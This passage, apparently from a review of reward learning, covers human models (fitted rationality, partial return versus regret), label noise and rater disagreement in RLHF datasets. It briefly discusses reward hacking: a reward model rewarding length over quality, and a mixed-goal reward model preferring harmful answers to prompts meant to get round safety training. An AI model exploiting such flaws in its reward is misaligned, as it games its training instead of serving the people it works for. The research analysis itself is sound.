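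Fitting β didn't help with optimism. The optimist described earlier overrates her ticket so much that at β = 1 she chooses it over the sure prize of 2 71% of the time, although the ticket is worth only 0.5. Any positive β predicts that she will usually take the better option, so the best fit is β = 0, which means random choice. If the ticket's prize is worth only 0.5, she takes the sure prize 87% of the time and the fitted β is 0.99. A β calibrated on one ticket therefore doesn't work for the other. Ghosal and colleagues found the same pattern in their grids, where the fitted β varied much more from reward to reward for optimists than for short-sighted people.

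A human model can also fit behaviour well without identifying the reward. When the simulated person was extremely short-sighted, the Boltzmann model matched her behaviour closely and almost equally well under every reward, so the learner couldn't tell which reward was hers.

An estimate of β also helps the learner decide which kind of feedback to ask for. Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were more informative than comparisons early on, but Ghosal and colleagues show that this depends on β. When β is low, a person's choices are very noisy, and if she can choose any path, she will often choose one that reveals little about her reward. A comparison can leave those paths out, so it is then more informative than a demonstration.

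Seven volunteers then gave demonstrations and comparisons for five known rewards. To infer each reward, the learner used a β fitted on the other four. The controls for demonstrating were slippery, and a fitted β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was largest when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. The sample is small, and the method assumes that people can adopt a reward on request and that they err the same way when pursuing their own. Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to estimate β without assuming this.

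### Several demonstrators with different skills

Data from several people offer another way to separate errors from preferences, if the people want the same thing and make different mistakes. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, propose a method called IRLEED that needs no calibration. Demonstrator i plans with a distorted version of the shared reward r,

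rᵢ = r + εᵢ

and chooses with her own rationality coefficient βᵢ. The deviation εᵢ represents her bias, and βᵢ represents her noise. The learner fits all of these together, and its estimate of the shared reward gives more weight to demonstrators with a higher β.

More than one reward can still fit the data equally well. Suppose three people with the same β behave as if passing a shop were worth 2, 4 and 6. The true value could be 4, with deviations of −2, 0 and 2, or 0, with deviations of 2, 4 and 6. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is only one of many equally good fits, so they can't guarantee that their method recovers it. In the neural-network version, they add a penalty for large deviations. In this example, a penalty on the squared deviations favours 4, the average. Using this penalty amounts to assuming that people's errors cancel out. If all three people overrate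 the shop, their shared error becomes part of the inferred reward.

The simulated tests suit this assumption. On grids, Beliaev and Pedarsani drew each demonstrator's deviations at random around zero, and IRLEED's policies earned 30.3% more reward on average than those from the standard maximum entropy method. In Lunar Lander, with demonstrators who were both noisy and biased, the learned policy scored 1.28 times as much as the best demonstrator, compared with 0.68 times for the same underlying algorithm without skill estimates.

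Beliaev and Pedarsani also combined recordings of human players with simulated expert play on two Atari games. On Space Invaders, adding the human recordings raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910, while the underlying algorithm's score stayed at about 755. The recordings came from screenshots with different colours and timing, so this result is clearer evidence that IRLEED tolerates mismatched data than that it corrects human error. Except on the grids, they measured only how well the policies performed and didn't examine the learned rewards.

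### Foresight that varies with the situation

A person's planner may also change from moment to moment. In their study of road crossing and overtaking, Kim and colleagues allowed for this by mixing planners with different horizons. The horizon isn't visible in the data, so the learner has to infer it.

They do this in two stages. First, they train one planner for each horizon, all with the same reward, and give every horizon equal weight. The horizons range from 2 to 10 steps in the crossing task and from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds in the driving task. Then they freeze the planners and the reward, and train another network to predict which horizons a person is using in each situation. They report that the model imitated people less well when they trained everything together.

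The more flexible human model changed the description of how people behaved more than the estimate of what they wanted. Its reward correlated with that of the standard model, which assumes unlimited foresight, at about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 in the driving task. Two training runs of the same method agreed only slightly better, if at all. The rewards may be similar partly because the two-stage procedure fixes the reward before the learner estimates how foresight varies. The participants' true rewards are unknown, so the study can't establish which estimate is closer to them.

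Better prediction isn't evidence of a better reward. Plain behavioural cloning infers no reward, yet it predicted 69% of actions in the crossing task and 79% in the driving task, more than the mixture did in either.

Kim and colleagues looked for independent evidence in questionnaires. In the crossing task, more anxious people varied their inferred horizon less, with a correlation of −0.30. This weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for task score. In the driving task, more impulsive people changed their inferred horizon more when they were close behind another car, with a correlation of 0.42 after the same control. But repeated training runs gave quite different estimates of this change for the same person, so the correlation is weak evidence that the learner has measured people's foresight.

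### Limiting the errors without modelling them

A learner can also avoid inferring the planner. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, the learner keeps every reward under which no demonstrator loses more than her stated limit.

Suppose mud reduces the reward for stepping into the lane by an unknown amount m, so the lane is worth 8 − m and the road 6.2. One walker takes the road, and we know that she loses at most 2 by her choice. Then 8 − m can't exceed 8.2, so m is at least −0.2. A second walker with the same reward and the same limit on her loss takes the lane. Then 8 − m must be at least 4.2, so m is at most 3.8. We can't tell from these walks why the walkers chose differently, but together the walks narrow m to between −0.2 and 3.8. The limit also rules out the reversed reward in any task where the demonstrator's loss under it would be too large.

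The limits have to be true. If the walkers don't mind mud, the one on the road loses 1.8. A limit of 1 would imply that m is at least 0.8, so the learner would discard the correct value. Limits that are too generous leave many rewards in the set. A reward that is the same everywhere always remains, because no one can lose under it. To choose among the remaining rewards, the learner picks one under which the demonstrators do much better than some baseline policy, which adds an assumption about who is competent.

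Under suitable conditions, modeling the demonstrators' limits can recover rewards that make the best policy optimal even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. Each demonstrator must be competent at a different part of the task. In a test on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 teleporters, each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one teleporter. Under the learned reward, the truly best policy fell short of optimal by 0.389 with one demonstrator, but by only 0.043 with 20. With a maximum entropy learner, the shortfall stayed at about 0.55 because that learner gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their common detours.

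The same approach worked on a small language-model task. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one of five arithmetic tools and made mistakes with the others. A model trained on all five demonstrators preferred a fully correct answer to a nearly correct one 75% of the time, up from 64% with one demonstrator. The maximum entropy version averaged 32%, worse than chance. In the grid test, at least, the maximum entropy learner assumed β = 1 for everyone in every situation, although each demonstrator was reliable with one teleporter and ignorant of the others. The comparison therefore shows the harm of a wrong human model, and a likelihood method that allowed for uneven skill might have done much better.

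In practice, the limits are often unknown. The researchers suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. That check requires an independent measure of good performance, which is hard to get when the reward is what the learner is trying to infer.

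## What people compare when they state a preference

The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between the scores of two stretches of behaviour into the probability that a person prefers one to the other, but it doesn't specify what the score measures. Many systems show people short clips, or *segments*, of a longer task. A person might judge a segment by what happens in it, by where it leads, or by how sensible the decisions in it were.

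### Partial return and regret

The usual assumption is that people score a segment σ by its *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within it:

partial return(σ) = Σ r(s, a)

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed *regret* instead, which measures how far the segment falls short of the best possible behaviour:

regret(σ) = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

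Here Q*(s, a) is the Q-value of an action if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards, and V*(s) is the highest such Q-value in the state. A step adds nothing to the regret if it is one of the best available. When every move succeeds, the sum simplifies to

regret(σ) = V*(start) − [partial return(σ) + V*(end)]

Suppose a walker receives a reward of −1 for every step until she gets home, with no discounting, and she starts five steps away. In one segment she takes two steps towards home, and in the other she takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so someone who judges by partial return is equally likely to choose either. The best possible return from the start is −5. The first segment ends three steps from home, where the best possible return is −3, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps from home, where the best possible return is −7,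 so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. At β = 1, someone who judges by regret prefers the first segment 98% of the time.

Luck also affects the two quantities differently. In the earlier example, the choice was between a sure prize worth 2 and a ticket with a 10% chance of a prize worth 5. If one clip shows someone buying the ticket and winning, and another shows someone taking the sure prize, their partial returns are 5 and 2. The partial return model therefore predicts that people will prefer the ticket clip 95% of the time. But the ticket was worth only 0.5 on average, so buying it has a regret of 1.5 even when it wins, and the regret model predicts that people will prefer the sure prize clip 82% of the time. A sensible person could prefer either clip, depending on whether she judged the outcomes or the decisions.

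The models agree if both segments start in the same place, both run to the end of the task, and every move succeeds. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids the partial return model for segments by comparing whole trajectories, but the learner must then work out which part of a long trajectory made it better.

### What unlimited comparisons reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret, enough comparisons identify the right optimal policies. Their argument runs as follows:

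1. The data contain every pair of segments of some fixed length, each compared infinitely often.
2. The learner assumes the same regret model that produced the answers, and it can consider any reward.
3. People choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time, so their answers rank all segments by regret.
4. The lowest possible regret is 0, and only segments made up entirely of optimal actions reach it.
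5. The top of the ranking therefore reveals the optimal actions, and any reward that reproduces the ranking has the right optimal policies.

The proof works even if people never make a mistake, but partial return offers no such guarantee. Consider a gamble with an even chance of winning w or losing 10, which a person can decline for 0. Accepting is right if w is 11 and wrong if w is 9. In both cases, someone who judges by partial return without error prefers a clip of a win to a clip of declining, and a clip of declining to a clip of a loss, so her answers can't show whether she should gamble. Noise would in principle make the two cases distinguishable, but only barely. At β = 1, she would prefer declining to winning about once in 60,000 comparisons if w is 11, and once in 8,100 if it is 9.

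Answers based on partial return can't always determine two other things, even when the answers are noisy. If the segments are equally long, adding a constant to the reward for every step changes both partial returns by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the answers. It can still change the best policy. In the walk home, adding 2 per step changes each step's reward from -1 to 1, which makes it best never to go home. If segments contain only one step, the discount factor doesn't affect partial return, so it can't be inferred from the answers.

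The proof shows what people's answers could reveal if they judged by regret. Its second premise is false if they judge in some other way, so the proof alone can't justify assuming that they judge by regret.

### Fifty people and a delivery van

To find out how people judge segments, Knox and colleagues recruited volunteers online to learn a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid. In the game, a van earned $50 for reaching its destination, lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and lost $1 or $2 per move depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. After practising, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

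When the researchers held the difference in partial return fixed, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more. The rank correlations were at least 0.3. On held-out answers, the regret model had a log loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for a coin toss. In other words, the three models typically gave the answer people chose a probability of 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret fits better, but it leaves a lot unexplained. (Some of this is unavoidable, because people could also answer "same", which costs any of these models at least 0.69.)

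The map was a reasonably hard test for the regret model because the researchers designed it so that people could easily spot bad moves but would struggle to find the best ones.

They then learned rewards from these answers and checked how well the van would do if it optimised them. With roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret learner came close to optimal more often than the partial return learner, and with about 180 or more, both always came close. In simulations on 100 random delivery maps, where each learner received answers generated by its own model, the regret learner did better at every dataset size.

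The researchers collected a second batch of human comparisons solely to improve the partial return learner's performance. Without that batch, the learner did worse than choosing moves at random.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain why the partial return learner sometimes did well even if people judge by regret. The partial return and regret models both add up one number per step. A partial return learner finds the numbers whose sums best explain people's answers and treats them as rewards. If people judge by regret, these numbers are the *optimal advantages*, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which measure how much worse each action is than the best one available. In the walk home, the learner infers 0 for a step towards home and −2 for a step away, although the true reward is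 −1 for both.

This mistake is harmless if the learner learns the advantages exactly. The best action in each state has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one, so no policy's total can exceed 0, and always taking the best action achieves that maximum. The optimal policies are therefore the right ones, whatever discount factor the agent uses.

The advantage is the true reward after potential shaping, with V* as the potential. An agent can use it to judge a step without waiting for the consequences. In simulations, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster from the advantages than from the true reward. But if the council diverts the road, the old advantages are still highest for the steps that used to lead home, as happened with the log-probability reward when the lane was diverted.

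Errors in the learned advantages also cause problems in the original environment. Adding a constant to every advantage doesn't change the comparison between two equally long segments, so the data don't ensure that the best action gets 0. Suppose the walker's advantages are all 1.5 too high, giving 1.5 for a step towards home and −0.5 for a step away. A step forward and a step back then earn 1 in total, so an agent that treats the advantages as rewards will pace back and forth forever. If the advantages are too low, an agent that should keep working indefinitely may instead try to end the task.

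Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 simulated runs on 90 small grids. They compared an agent that treated the learned numbers as rewards with one that took the action with the highest number in each state. The two agents performed equally well in all but 75 runs. In 73 of those, the agent that did better was the one the researchers expected, based on the total reward of the best loop, a path that returns to where it began. The first agent avoids ending the task when that total is positive and tries to end it when the total is negative.

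A partial remedy is to include segments that continue past the end of the task, where every further step has a reward of 0. This pulls the best action's number towards 0, but not all the way. The simulated people in these runs all judged by regret, so the results show how much harm the mistake does when people judge that way, not whether people actually do.

### Single replies in a longer conversation

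The same confusion may affect language models. To fine-tune one, developers typically ask people to compare two replies, train a network to score replies from these comparisons, and then train the model to produce high-scoring replies. Each reply counts as a one-step segment. Knox and colleagues point out that developers of systems such as ChatGPT treated the score as a reward but maximised it separately for each reply, even though a conversation has many turns. This amounts to a discount factor of 0, which they say nobody had explained.

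If raters judge by regret, the score is the reply's optimal advantage, which already includes its effect on the rest of the conversation, so choosing the highest-scoring reply each time is correct. The training program stays the same, and Knox and colleagues claim only that this is a more consistent interpretation of what developers were already doing. The interpretation depends on raters considering how well the conversation could go after each reply, and the evidence that people judge this way comes from the delivery game, not from comparisons of text.

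The interpretation matters if developers want a reward that applies across a whole conversation. Under the partial return model, comparisons of single replies give the same reward whatever discount factor the developers choose. Under the regret model, the discount factor matters, but the learner must re-estimate optimal advantages whenever its candidate reward changes, which is difficult for a task as complex as conversation. Knox and colleagues also warn that partial return is not a safe assumption, because it often introduces an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the task.

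### What the person thinks will happen next

A general objection to regret is that it takes a lot of computation. To score segments under a candidate reward, the learner has to know the best behaviour under that reward, so it must compute values at every step of the fitting. Knox and colleagues reduce this computation by calculating in advance how much of each feature, such as coins or brick road, a set of policies would collect. The value of a policy under any candidate reward is then a weighted sum, and the learner uses approximately the best policy in the set. This worked for a reward with six features, but fitting was slower than with partial return and sometimes unstable. In a complex task, it may also be hard to choose a suitable set of policies.

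A deeper objection is that people may not know what the best behaviour is. Suppose an observer wrongly believes that two steps away from home would take the walker to a short cut, leaving her only one step from home. The observer therefore prefers the segment that leads away. If a learner assumes that preferences reflect regret, and its model of the environment correctly omits the short cut, it must infer that the observer wants the walker to go there for its own sake.

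Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose *bootstrapped return* to deal with this:

bootstrapped return(σ) = Σ r(s, a) + V(end)

V is the person's own estimate, accurate or not, of the future reward from the end of the segment. The observer scores the segment towards home at −2 − 3 = −5 and the one leading away at −2 − 1 = −3, and so prefers the one leading away. The learner treats r and V as separate unknowns. If two segments end in the same place, V is the same for both, so a preference between them depends only on r. The observer prefers whichever takes fewer steps, and the learner can infer from this that each step has negative reward. It can then explain the preference for the segment leading away by a high V at the supposed short cut, without wrongly inferring a reward there.

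Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two axioms. The first is that some reward represents the person's preferences over complete futures, including uncertain ones. The second is that she ranks segments by the futures she imagines following them, and always imagines those futures in the same way. They also assume her beliefs imply that the starting point makes no difference in the long run. Under these assumptions, some pair of r and V fits her preferences, and in any such pair, r ranks complete futures as she does.

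They also ask when a learner that assumes one quantity can cope with people who use another. The table shows whether it is certain to recover a reward that matches the person's preferences, given unlimited data and, where people judge by regret, correct knowledge of the environment:

| People judge by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
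|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | yes | yes | yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | no | no | no |
| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

The first "yes" applies to a different setting from Knox and colleagues' proof that preferences based on partial return can fail to identify the optimal policies, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Marklund and Van Roy consider tasks that never end, where adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policies are optimal, and they allow comparisons between segments of different lengths.

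Learning V as well as r takes a lot of data. In a simulation on a 5 by 5 grid, two people had the same goal, but one of them believed the robot could walk through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The learner recovered the shared reward from either person's answers, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, about eight times as many as the 50 people gave in the delivery study. Comparing segments that end in the same place speeds up learning. Marklund and Van Roy didn't test the model on real people.

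In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) also object that people may not know the optimal policy. They assume that a person adds up the rewards in the segment and estimates how well the policy she is watching will do from there. If a robot keeps turning back at the gate, she won't give it much credit for approaching the gate again, even though a better robot would go through. The training algorithm they based on this assumption outperformed others in most of their tests on simulated robots and a language model. These tests compare algorithms, so they don't establish how people judge segments.

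### Teaching people to match the model

A developer can also keep the human model and change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this in the delivery game, using different people for each model. They taught everyone the rewards and compared each group's answers with those of an untreated group:

| Intervention | People per group | Answers closer to partial return? | Answers closer to regret? |
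|---|---|---|---|
| Display each segment's score | 39–43 | yes | yes |
| Train people to use the score | 10 | yes | yes |
| Train them, then switch to a new game | 10 | yes | no |
| Change the question | 9 | yes, slightly | no significant change |

Showing people the scores only demonstrates that they can be influenced, because calculating the scores requires the reward the learner is trying to find. Training is more practical. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret training didn't carry over to the new game because it tired people out, and those who received it did report more trouble concentrating. Regret also had less room to improve, because untrained people's answers in the new game already fitted regret better than the answers of people trained in partial return fitted partial return. This supports the earlier finding that people lean towards regret, although some of the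 same researchers ran both studies and both used grid games.

The learned reward wasn't always better when people's preferences matched the assumed model more closely. In the original game, people trained to use partial return followed it more closely, but the rewards learned from their answers were worse than those learned from untrained people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that partial return leaves out. Training people to use regret led to better rewards in both games.

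Changing the question is the easiest intervention. The researchers asked one group which path had better immediate outcomes and another which path reflected better decision-making, instead of asking which path they preferred. Both questions improved the learned rewards, even though people's answers changed little. The researchers expect such methods to be most useful for training language models on longer tasks, since most current fine-tuning compares single replies, where it makes little difference which quantity people compare.

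The researchers also tried new questions in a version of the game with tunnels that send the van to a random location. With random moves, regret differs from the *change in expected return*, which is the partial return plus V*(end) − V*(start). This quantity includes luck, so buying the winning ticket scores 5 − 2 = 3, although it has a regret of 1.5. One group was asked which path they would prefer to start with, a question meant to encourage them to count luck. The only statistically significant effect was to move answers closer to regret, which ignores luck. Each group had only ten people, so it remains unclear how people treat luck when they compare segments.

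## Mistaken labels and raters who differ

People's answers could mislead a learner even if we knew what they compare when they state a preference. A rater can click the wrong button or overlook an error in a reply, and two careful raters can want different things. A *reward model* is the network that scores a language model's replies during training. It usually learns from such answers through the Bradley–Terry model, which treats all disagreement as noise around one shared score.

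### Flips at a constant rate

The simplest mistake is a flip, where a rater records the opposite of what she prefers. Suppose raters truly prefer reply A to reply B 95% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.94, and 10% of labels are flipped at random. The share of labels that favour A is then

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

A learner that ignores the flips infers a gap of ln(0.86 / 0.14), or 1.82. With a true preference probability p and a flip rate e, the observed probability is

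q = e + (1 − 2e) × p

If e is below one half, q is above one half whenever p is, so the better reply in each pair is still preferred more often than not.

Flipped labels distort the sizes of the gaps more. At a 10% flip rate, q can't exceed 0.9, so no fitted gap can exceed ln 9, or 2.20. Small gaps shrink by about a fifth, but a gap of 6.9 shrinks to 2.19. The learner can therefore barely distinguish a reply that is much better from one that is overwhelmingly better.

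The learner can also get the order wrong if raters compare only some of the pairs. Suppose replies A, B, M and C have true scores of 6, 5.9, 2.95 and 0, and raters compare A with C, B with M, and M with C. The learner infers that A is 2.18 above C, B is 1.82 above M, and M is 1.82 above C. That puts B about 3.6 above C, so the learner ranks B above A. This happens because the flips shrink the one large gap more than the two smaller gaps combined.

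*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) contains an early example of a human model with an error term. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's comparisons of short clips. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random, reasoning that people's error rate doesn't fall to zero, however large the difference between the clips. Half of all random answers are right, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5%.

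The error term also limits the influence of a single bad label. If two clips' scores differ by 10, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model gives a probability of about one in 22,000 that a rater will choose the lower-scoring clip, so the learner will distort its scores a lot to fit such a label. With the error term, that probability is just over 5%. Christiano and colleagues didn't test their method without this term, so their results don't show how much it helped.

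*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of simulated raters with several defects. Some raters choose by the Boltzmann model, and some give more weight to what happens near the end of a clip. Others skip pairs where both clips are poor, call two similar clips equal, or flip their answer at a fixed rate. Learning methods that did well with a perfect rater often did poorly with raters who gave wrong answers. The benchmark lets researchers study one defect at a time, but its designers chose the defects, and each follows a simple rule.

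### Errors that depend on the item

Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly. Suppose a correct reply competes with a wrong one that is better written. 40% of raters check the facts and prefer the correct reply 95% of the time, while the other 60% don't check and always choose the better-written one. The correct reply gets 0.4 × 0.95, or 38%, of the labels, and the learner scores the wrong reply higher by 0.49. More labels only reduce the uncertainty in this wrong estimate. This error is a bias, but it looks like noise to anyone who sees only a mixture of answers.

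Labeling errors can distort the learned reward even if the better reply gets most of the labels in every pair. Suppose raters truly prefer the better reply 95% of the time, but flip 5% of labels when it is the longer one and 30% when it is the shorter one. The better reply then gets 90.5% and 68% of the labels, which correspond to score gaps of 2.25 and 0.75. A learner that scores replies by quality and length will fit these gaps exactly with 1.50 for the difference in quality and 0.75 for the difference in length. If the length bonus grows in proportion, a worse reply whose extra length is three times that in the data gets a bonus of 2.25, which outweighs the 1.50 for quality. Training a language model to produce high-scoring replies would quickly push it toward such replies.

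In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) attribute this kind of failure to noisy, subjective human labels and to neural networks' tendency to rely on superficial features, such as length, phrasing and style, that happen to predict those labels. They argue that each problem makes the other worse.

One approach keeps the Bradley–Terry model but changes how the network computes a score. Each reply activates a few non-negative factors, and the score is their weighted sum. Training pushes most activations and weights towards zero, which is meant to remove superficial features. This assumes that a few factors explain people's preferences and that the misleading ones aren't among them. But if raters favour longer replies, length helps predict their labels, so sparsity alone is unlikely to remove it.

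### Winning often and winning by a lot

The Bradley–Terry model can rank options wrongly even if every comparison is accurate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *AnyRank*, show this with three imaginary robot policies, scored from 0 to 1 by how much of a task they complete:

| Policy | Score on each attempt | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 with probability 30%, otherwise 0 | 0.30 |
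| Second | 1 with probability 70%, otherwise 0 | 0.70 |
| Third | 0.8 or 0.9, equally often | 0.85 |

The rater always prefers the higher score. The second policy beats the third whenever it succeeds, which is 70% of the time. If we settle ties with a coin toss, it also beats the first 70% of the time. The third beats the first 70% of the time. A Bradley–Terry learner therefore ranks the second policy highest, with the third about 0.58 below it, even though the third has the highest average score. In simulations, Badithela and colleagues found that more data made the learner more confident in the wrong ranking.

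The second policy wins by 0.1 or 0.2 and loses by 0.8 or 0.9, but the comparisons record only which policy won. The Bradley–Terry model can recover the averages if every option has the same distribution of noise around its average, but here the distributions are very different. The ranking can also fail when the noise is symmetric. Suppose options X, Y and Z have averages of 1.1, 1 and 0, with normal noise that has a standard deviation of 3 for X and 0.1 for the others. X beats Y 51% of the time but beats Z only 64% of the time, whereas Y almost always beats Z. With equal numbers of each comparison, the learner ranks Y above X.

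For robots, an easy solution is to average the scores directly. Badithela and colleagues point out that comparisons are more useful for language models, because nobody has a precise measure of a reply's quality. Without such a measure, the problem is also harder to notice. A model whose replies are usually slightly better than a rival's but occasionally disastrous will win most comparisons.

### Raters who want different things

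Differences between raters can have the same effect as differences between attempts. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A by 1 point and 40% prefer B by 10 points. If everyone always chooses the option they prefer, 60% of labels favour A, and the learner scores A higher by ln 1.5, or 0.41. But averaged over all raters, B is better by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 points.

Noise can change which reply gets more labels. If the raters follow the Boltzmann model with β = 1, those who slightly prefer A choose it only 73% of the time, while those who strongly prefer B almost never choose A. A then gets 44% of the labels, so the learner ranks B higher. A gets most of the labels again once β exceeds about 1.6. The strength of people's preferences affects the labels only through how often they err, so estimating it requires β. Even with β, the learner can't determine whether 10 points for one person matter as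 much as 10 points for another.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the learner's data, such as who the rater is and which criterion she has in mind. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks options by the *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the alternatives on average.

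The Borda count can contradict both the majority and the average preference, and it depends on which alternatives are in the data. Suppose 60% of raters rank four replies A, B, C, D, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, D, A. If raters compare only A and B, A wins 60% of the time. If they compare all four, A still beats each of the others 60% of the time, but B beats A 40% of the time and beats C and D every time, an average of 80%. The learner therefore ranks B above A, even though no rater's preference between A and B has changed.

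To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that people judge the reply by conflicting standards. They tested the model on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which some raters compared replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on the mixture often preferred harmful answers to prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Penalising replies with a wide spread of scores made such preferences less common, with little loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

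In their survey of preference learning, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) cite a proof that pairwise comparisons can't identify the hidden types of rater in a mixed group. They report that identifying these types requires rankings of three or more replies.

For example, half of the raters in one group might rank three replies A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, while everyone in a second group answers at random. Every comparison splits evenly in both groups, so we couldn't tell them apart however many comparisons we collected. We could with full rankings, because nobody in the first group ranks B first, while a third of the second group does. Recording who gave each answer would also help, because everyone in the first group who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, but only half of such raters in the second group do.

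### How much disagreement the datasets contain

Published rates of agreement are well below 100%. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the raters who supplied their training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), who collected HH-RLHF, reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its paid raters about 63% of the time.

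These figures don't directly give an error rate. If two raters have the same underlying preference and each independently errs with probability e, they agree with probability

(1 − e)² + e²

If two raters make errors independently and at the same rate, an agreement rate of 73% implies an error rate of 16%, and 63% implies 24%. If Anthropic's researchers were always right, the 63% would instead imply an error rate of 37% for the paid raters. And if nobody made any errors but people were split 84 to 16 on each pair, two of them would still agree 73% of the time. Asking each person twice, as in the experiments on repeated choices, would help tell these cases apart.

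A more recent estimate covers five datasets. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used a program called Cleanlab to flag labels that may be wrong:

| Dataset | Source of labels | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and a language model | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | a language model | 6.1% |
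| HH-RLHF | people | 39.0% |
| SHP | people | 47.8% |

Cleanlab uses a classifier trained on other examples to predict each label. Roughly speaking, it flags a label when the classifier confidently predicts a different one. It therefore measures how hard the labels are to predict, not how many are wrong. If the classifier had learned nothing and the two labels were equally common, Cleanlab would flag about half of the labels. It would flag very few labels from a judge that always makes the same mistake, so the low figure for UltraFeedback shows that its labels are consistent but not that they are correct.

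The high figure for HH-RLHF may also come from the format of the data. Pan and colleagues report 321,600 samples, exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in the public training set. This suggests that they labelled each reply separately, as good if the rater chose it and bad if she didn't. Suppose an easy question gets replies of quality 8 and 7, and a hard question gets replies of quality 3 and 2. The raters correctly choose the 8 and the 3. But to a classifier that judges replies one at a time, the bad label on the 7 and the good label on the 3 will seem wrong. That is half the labels, even though both comparisons are right. The three datasets with low estimates contain ratings of single replies, which avoid this problem.

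Pan and colleagues give few details of how they applied Cleanlab to these datasets and report no human check of the flagged labels. The 63% agreement shows that disagreement about HH-RLHF is real, but the 39% figure is better read as the share of labels to which one classifier gave a low probability than as the share that are mistakes. Some of the flagged labels are probably errors, some reflect differences in taste, and some may be correct comparisons that look wrong out of context.

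### Correcting for known error rates

If the learner knows the flip rate, it can reverse the flip formula. From q = 0.86 and e = 0.1, it recovers p = 0.95 and the original gap of 2.94. If it assumes a flip rate of 5%, it infers a gap of 2.20, which is too small but closer than 1.82. If it assumes 14% or more, no finite gap fits the data, because flips at that rate would leave at most 86% of labels in favour of A. Assuming too few mistakes is therefore safer than assuming too many. A developer can estimate the rate by including questions with obvious answers, but raters may make fewer mistakes on those.

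A second remedy gives each rater her own rationality coefficient β, as IRLEED does for demonstrators. Suppose two replies differ by 1 point, and the learner doesn't know which is better. A careful rater with β = 2 chooses A, and a careless one with β = 0.5 chooses B. The odds that A is better are then e^(2 − 0.5), or about 4.5 to 1. If the learner assumed the same β for both raters, their labels would cancel out. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) describes a related method that estimates how often each rater reports the true order, and applies it to human judgements of how difficult texts are to read.

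Both methods assume that the raters share one underlying preference. If 60% of raters consistently want one thing and 40% consistently want the opposite, the best fit gives the minority β = 0 and ignores all their feedback. A learner designed to discount careless raters would then discount people who disagree with the majority.

Economists have also tried to avoid assuming a noise distribution. In *Maximum Score Estimation of the Stochastic Utility Model of Choice* (1975), Manski looks for the weights that most often give the higher score to the option people chose. With two options, the main assumption is that people choose the better one more than half the time. The flip rate can otherwise vary from item to item.

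Because this assumption is weaker, the method learns much more slowly. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the amount of data, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for a standard method. It also still fails when most raters are misled, as with the well-written wrong reply that got 62% of the labels.

### Leaving out labels that don't fit

SelectiveRM, a method from Pan and colleagues, assumes that similar replies deserve similar scores and discards the labels that conflict most with this assumption. It doesn't need a formula for how labeling errors arise.

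SelectiveRM uses *optimal transport*, a way of matching two sets of items at the lowest total cost. One set contains the replies with their recorded labels, and the other contains the replies with the reward model's predictions. The cost of matching label i to prediction j is

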